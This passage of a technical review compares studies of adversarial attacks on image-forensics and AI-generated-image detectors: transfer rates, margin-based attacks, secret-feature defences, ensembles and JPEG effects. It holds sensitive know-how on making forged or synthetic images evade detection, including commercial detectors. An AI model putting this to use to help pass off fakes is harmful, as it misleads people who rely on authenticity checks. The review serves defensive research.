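The paper concludes that the attack is much less effective on detectors it was not computed for, but in this table that is true mainly for median filtering. For the other manipulations, including three milder versions not shown in the table, no detector caught more than about 18% of the attacked patches.

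Attacks transferred less well from other source networks. After an attack computed on Xception, the small network still detected 39% of the patches compressed at quality 70. The support-vector machine and the SPAM-like network still detected at least 99% of the median-filtered patches.

Strangely, when the attacks were computed on the SPAM-like network, all four detectors, including the attacked one, caught 32% to 33% of the strongly blurred patches and about 19% of the enlarged ones. Such uniform rates would make sense if the attack had left those patches unchanged, perhaps because the network was so confident that its gradient rounded to zero. But the paper reports the same PSNR for all the attacked images, which does not fit this explanation.

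Gragnaniello and colleagues suspected that the attacks on median-filtered images exploited weaknesses of one detector without restoring the missing traces, so they also tried a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from pristine ones. The best version cut detection of the 7 × 7 median filter to 4% for the support-vector machine, 18% for the SPAM-like network, 36% for Xception and 49% for the small network. It fooled the attacked network less reliably than the sign method did, but its effect was more even across detectors.

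### Different training data and different networks

Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, separated the effects of differences in training data and in architecture between the source and the target. They trained the same small network once on photographs from cameras (the RAISE collection) and once on photographs from phones and tablets (VISION). They also trained a deeper network, with nine convolutional layers, on the RAISE photographs. The tasks were to detect whether an image had been filtered with a 5 × 5 median filter and whether it had been reduced to 80% of its size.

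Each test used the iterated sign method on 500 patches. The weak setting gave a PSNR of about 58 to 60 dB and an average change of about 0.26 grey levels. The strong setting gave 40 dB and about 2.5 grey levels. Both settings fooled the source network every time. The table shows how often they fooled the target.

| Task | Source and target | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median filter | Small network, RAISE to VISION | 4% | 85% |
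| Median filter | Small network, VISION to RAISE | 7% | 94% |
| Median filter | Small to deeper network, both RAISE | 18% | 82% |
| Median filter | Small, VISION to deeper, RAISE | 0.8% | 80% |
| Resizing | Small network, RAISE to VISION | 5% | 69% |
| Resizing | Small network, VISION to RAISE | 0% | 0.2% |
| Resizing | Small to deeper network, both RAISE | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Resizing | Small, VISION to deeper, RAISE | 0.2% | 0.4% |

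Barni and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples generally do not transfer between forensic detectors. Their results with weak attacks support this, but the strong attack on median-filter detectors transferred in about 80% of cases or more, even when both the network and the training data differed. However, they report that the strong attack left visible artefacts, especially in smooth areas.

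The resizing results also differ by direction, since attacks computed on the RAISE network fooled the VISION network 69% of the time, but the reverse almost never worked. In the linear model, the angle between two detectors is the same in both directions, so different distances to the boundaries would have to explain the gap. Real networks are not linear, and their gradients may also align on some images but not others.

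The saliency-map attack, which changes a few pixels by large amounts, transferred well in only one case, at 78%. Barni and colleagues suggest that the attack fits the source network too closely because it selects the pixels that network is most sensitive to.

Every test was repeated with pixel values rounded to whole numbers. Rounding had little effect on transfer and mattered mainly on the source network. It would erase most of the weak perturbations, but these had hardly transferred anyway, and the strong ones are large enough to survive.

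### Raising the margin

In *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020) argued that these failures came largely from the way popular attack software minimises distortion. It leaves images so close to the source's boundary that a slightly different boundary is enough to defeat the attack. They changed the stopping rule so that an attack continues until

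z(pristine) − z(manipulated) > c,

where z is a logit of the source network and c is the required margin. They had first tried to control the attack's strength through PSNR, but more distortion did not reliably produce a stronger attack. They use logits because the gradient of the final probability tends to vanish beyond the boundary.

The tests covered median filtering, resizing and added noise, using three network designs and the same two photo datasets. The table shows results for the Carlini–Wagner attack, first with no margin and then with the largest margin tested.

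| Task | What differs | Transfer, no margin | PSNR | Transfer, largest margin | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median filter | Network | 8.4% | 69.1 dB | 91.2% | 48.1 dB |
| Median filter | Training data | 0.2% | 72.0 dB | 95.0% | 45.2 dB |
| Median filter | Both | 0.0% | 70.5 dB | 78.0% | 45.1 dB |
| Added noise | Training data | 0.2% | 65.0 dB | 95.4% | 45.5 dB |
| Resizing | Network | 1.2% | 71.5 dB | 64.4% | 32.2 dB |
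| Resizing | Training data | 9.8% | 68.3 dB | 39.2% | 45.9 dB |
| Resizing | Both | 0.8% | 73.3 dB | 17.0% | 33.6 dB |

Li and colleagues conclude that a larger margin raises transfer above 80% in most cases while keeping the PSNR above 30 dB. With the best of their four attacks, transfer exceeds 80% in nine of the 12 combinations of task, source and target in their tables. The other three all involve resizing. In another resizing case they mention, transfer from a deep network to a small one reached only about 20%. They attribute such failures to a gradient that has almost vanished.

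The transfer results also allow a rough estimate of how similar the gradients of two detectors are. When Li and colleagues transferred attacks on median-filter detection from the small network to the deeper one, success rose from 0.2% at 72.0 dB to 56% at 52.2 dB, where the distortion was about ten times as large. If both boundaries were equally far away and both networks were linear, the typical cosine between their gradients would be about 0.1. Random directions in a patch of 128 by 128 pixels would have a typical cosine of 1/128, or 0.008, so the gradients are related but far from parallel.

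A larger margin does not always improve transfer. In one resizing test, Carlini–Wagner's transfer rate fell from 85.2% to 80.4% when the margin rose from 80 to 100. Li and colleagues suggest that some images had moved so far that they crossed the target's boundary a second time, back to the manipulated side.

Raising the margin to improve transfer also helps the perturbation survive rounding, because the root-mean-square distortion rises from about 0.06 grey levels at 72 dB to about 1.4 at 45 dB.

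### Keeping the features secret

Chen and colleagues based a defence on the difficulty of transferring an attack from one detector to another. The analyst picks k of the 686 SPAM features at random, trains a support-vector machine on those alone and keeps the selection secret. They assume the attacker knows everything else, including the training images, but cannot query the detector. The attacker therefore attacks a detector that uses all the features.

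Their theory assumes that the features of manipulated and pristine images follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. If the features are also independent with equal variances, an attack on the full detector still pushes the selected features in the right direction, but possibly not far enough. Let z be the full detector's mean score divided by its standard deviation. Let α be the attack's strength, with α = 1 placing the image on the full detector's boundary, and η the share of z² that the selected features retain. Under attack, the reduced detector has a standardised mean score of

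z(1 − α)/√(1/η + α² − 2α).

With z = 4 and η = 0.1, the reduced detector misses about 10% of manipulated images without an attack. It misses 60% when α is 1.2 and 90% when α is 2. An attack that reaches the full detector's boundary succeeds at least half the time, so hiding independent features gives little protection.

Correlated features help the defender more, because the attack can then move some features away from their average values for pristine images. For example, a detector might use two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. They average (1, 0.5) for manipulated images and (−1, −0.5) for pristine ones. The best detector uses weights proportional to (2, −1), because a high first feature partly explains a high second one. The smallest attack on a typical manipulated image moves it from (1, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.8), which is on the detector's boundary.

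For a detector that uses only the first feature, the value is still positive, at 0.4, so it classifies the image as manipulated. For a detector that uses only the second, the attack raises the value from 0.5 to 0.8, which makes the image look more manipulated. Doubling the attack's strength moves the image to (−0.2, 1.1), which fools the first detector but further increases the second's confidence that the image is manipulated.

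In simulations with hundreds of correlated features of similar variance, Chen and colleagues found that the attack direction became almost perpendicular to the best direction when k was small, so extra attack strength was mostly wasted.

The experiments used the pixel-domain attack that had defeated the full detectors on every image. Detectors that used 20 random features missed far fewer attacked images. The ranges cover three margins, and each result averages 100 random selections of features.

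| Manipulation | Missed, no attack | Missed, attacked, all features | Missed, attacked, 20 random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive histogram equalisation | 1.3% | 100% | 36–55% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 0% | 100% | 29–59% |

Chen and colleagues summarise this as a fall in the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to less than 40%. That describes only the lower end of each range, and an attacker who accepts more distortion can still succeed more than half the time. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation made the defence much stronger.

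An attacker who knows about the defence can train many detectors on random selections of features and attack their average. Chen and colleagues tried this with 50 and 100 detectors. It worked about as well as attacking the full detector, except for median filtering, where it worked less well. They tested this only on feature vectors, without producing attacked images, and left other adaptive strategies to future work.

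### Fooling several detectors at once

An analyst can also run several detectors on the same image. Fan, Agarwal and Farid (2018), in *Rebroadcast Attacks*, studied a network that detects photographs of screens and prints. Forgers take such photographs to give an edited picture the file properties of an original. The researchers attacked the network, added the attacked images to the training data, trained a new network, and repeated this for six rounds. Each new network caught more than 97% of the earlier attacks but missed the next one.

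The second to fifth networks still had a high detection rate on images that fooled the sixth, so using all the networks together looked like a good defence. When Fan and colleagues attacked all the networks at once, the mean squared error reached 102.7 by the third round, a PSNR of about 28 dB.

But much of this apparent protection came from a poorly tuned attack. With steps a tenth of the size, the attacker fooled all six networks with a mean squared error of at most 3.5, which corresponds to a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 43 dB. This shows that one small perturbation can fool several networks, which is also what an attacker needs when the target is unknown. The tests do not measure transfer, however, because the attacker had access to every network.

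### Detectors of AI-generated images

More recent work concerns detectors meant to distinguish photographs from generated images. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a detector that was trained on images from only one generator, ProGAN, but also recognised images from about ten others. Its AUC was 0.97, and it stayed above 0.94 after JPEG compression and blurring.

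An attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector needed a distortion of only about 0.013 grey levels to cut detection of generated images to 50%, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real photographs. Saving the altered images as PNG files erased the attack completely. Carlini and Farid then allowed changes of at most one grey level and minimised the number of altered pixels. Altering 1% of the pixels fooled the detector on half of the images, and altering 4% fooled it on 90%. These images could still fool the detector after being saved as PNG or even JPEG files.

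Altering the lowest-order bit of every pixel reduced the detector's AUC to 0.0005, meaning it almost always ranked generated images as more authentic than real ones. To attack the detector without access to it, Carlini and Farid trained a simpler one with an error rate about three times as high. Perturbations computed on this simpler detector reduced the original's AUC to 0.22. Both detectors were trained on ProGAN images, which may have made transfer easier.

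Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, tested transfer across more varied detectors. They attacked both real and generated images with PGD, using budgets of 8, 16 and 32 grey levels, and released the results as a public benchmark. Some of the seven detectors are convolutional networks, and others build on CLIP, a general-purpose image network. The table gives the AUC of five detectors at a budget of 16 grey levels. The last column gives each detector's AUC under an attack computed on the other six together.

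| Detector under test | Attacked directly | Attack from a CLIP-based detector | Attack from a convolutional detector | Attack from the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang (convolutional) | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Corvi (convolutional) | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Ojha (CLIP-based) | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Koutlis (CLIP-based) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Cavia (small patches) | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

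An attack computed on one detector transferred well to others in the same family but often poorly to detectors in the other family. When the attack was computed on six detectors together, the attacker did not need to know the target's family. Random noise of comparable size did far less damage, so most of the effect came from the perturbation's direction.

Saving these images as PNG files changed the AUC by at most 0.01, as expected for perturbation budgets this large. However, Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call the perturbations imperceptible and report clearly measurable structural changes at 16 and 32 grey levels.

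The attack also transferred to detectors that were not used to make the benchmark, though less evenly. At 16 grey levels, the AUC of five recent detectors fell by 20% to 81%. One dropped from 0.70 to 0.56 and another from 0.93 to 0.34. In a small test of 50 generated images, the commercial detector Sightengine caught 66% without the attack and none with it. HIVE, another commercial detector, caught 60% without the attack and 44% with it.

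Transfer between two detectors can also depend heavily on its direction. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on images from five generators. One of its attacks, Tricker, trains a network once to alter any image it receives. When the researchers trained Tricker on the detector RINE and tested it on images from other generators, a second detector, GramNet, caught only 6% of the attacked images. When they trained it on GramNet instead, RINE caught 96%.

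### Compression can weaken both the attack and the detector

When a detector misses an attacked and compressed image, the cause may be the perturbation, the compression, or both. Also testing the detector on compressed images without a perturbation separates the two effects. Awad and colleagues did this with JPEG at quality 75. Their detectors caught 90.4% of the unattacked generated images before compression and 55.1% afterwards.

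The table shows the effect of Tricker and two iterative attacks, MIG and MuMoDIG, which had a budget of 16 grey levels. The last two columns give the share of detections that each attack removes, compared with unattacked images that went through the same processing.

| Attack | Tested on | Detected | Detected after JPEG | Removed by attack | Removed by attack, with JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
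| MIG | Attacked detector | 1.6% | 0.5% | 98% | 99% |
| MuMoDIG | Attacked detector | 0.4% | 2.8% | 99.6% | 95% |
| Tricker | Attacked detector | 0.7% | 32.2% | 99% | 42% |
| MIG | Other detectors | 45.8% | 46.4% | 49% | 16% |
| MuMoDIG | Other detectors | 51.1% | 45.8% | 43% | 17% |
| Tricker | Other detectors | 68.0% | 54.8% | 25% | 0.5% |

After JPEG compression, Tricker's perturbation contributed almost nothing to evading other detectors. Compression lowers the detection rate from 68.0% to 54.8%, which Awad and colleagues describe as improved evasion, but the rate for compressed images without any attack is 55.1%. MIG's detection rate on other detectors stays nearly constant under compression, but this does not mean that its perturbation survived well, because compression removed most of the perturbation's effect while making the detectors worse by about the same amount.

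When the attacker had perfect knowledge of the detector, the two iterative attacks kept nearly all their effect. Perturbations of up to 16 grey levels can evidently survive JPEG compression at quality 75 when they are tailored to the detector.

These averages combine results that differed between pairs of detectors. Awad and colleagues report that processing strengthened evasion where transfer was already strong and weakened it where transfer was weak. They also used a fixed decision threshold. If compression shifts the scores of all images towards "real", an analyst could recover some detections by moving the threshold, at the risk of more false alarms.

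Eddoubi and colleagues also compressed their transferred attacks at quality 75, but compared the results with the detectors' performance on uncompressed, unattacked images, so the measured loss combines the effects of the attack and the compression. For the CLIP-based detectors, the attack alone cut the AUC by 87% to 98% at 16 grey levels, while the attack and compression together cut it by only 45% to 67%, so compression must have weakened the perturbation. For the other detectors, the combined loss of 56% to 83% could come from a surviving perturbation, from the detectors' own weakness to compression, or from both.

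Whether compression helps a detector can depend on the quality setting. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) examines detectors that measure how well a generator can reproduce an image. Compression at quality 90 made three such detectors slightly more robust to attacks of 2 to 8 grey levels. Stronger compression harmed the detectors themselves more than it helped against the attacks.

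*TIGA* (2026) builds the attack into the process of generating an image instead of adding a perturbation to a finished one. After compression at quality 10, the detectors still accepted 97% of its images as real. At quality 30, they accepted 29% of the images attacked with PGD and 2% of those attacked with SimBA, a query-based method. Since so few SimBA images passed, compression at quality 30 probably does not by itself make generated images pass as real. Compression at quality 10 may do so, which makes the 97% harder to interpret. With strong random noise added, nearly all images passed regardless of the attack, and the study attributes this to the noise itself.

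Attackers can also design perturbations to transfer better. *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector* (2025) combines gradients computed on pixels and on frequencies, and finds that the combined attack transfers better than one using either alone. In most tests with JPEG, blur and noise, the combined attack also reduced the RINE detector's accuracy more than competing attacks did.

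Social platforms may resize and recompress shared images with settings that the attacker does not know. Awad and colleagues tested JPEG, blur and resizing separately but did not model any platform's processing. Eddoubi and colleagues cite TrueFake, a collection of generated images shared through Facebook, X and Telegram, but that collection covers ordinary degradation rather than attacks. An attacker could compute perturbations over many possible kinds of processing, as adaptive attacks on compression do. Eddoubi and colleagues expect this to reduce transfer to unknown detectors, but they did not test it.
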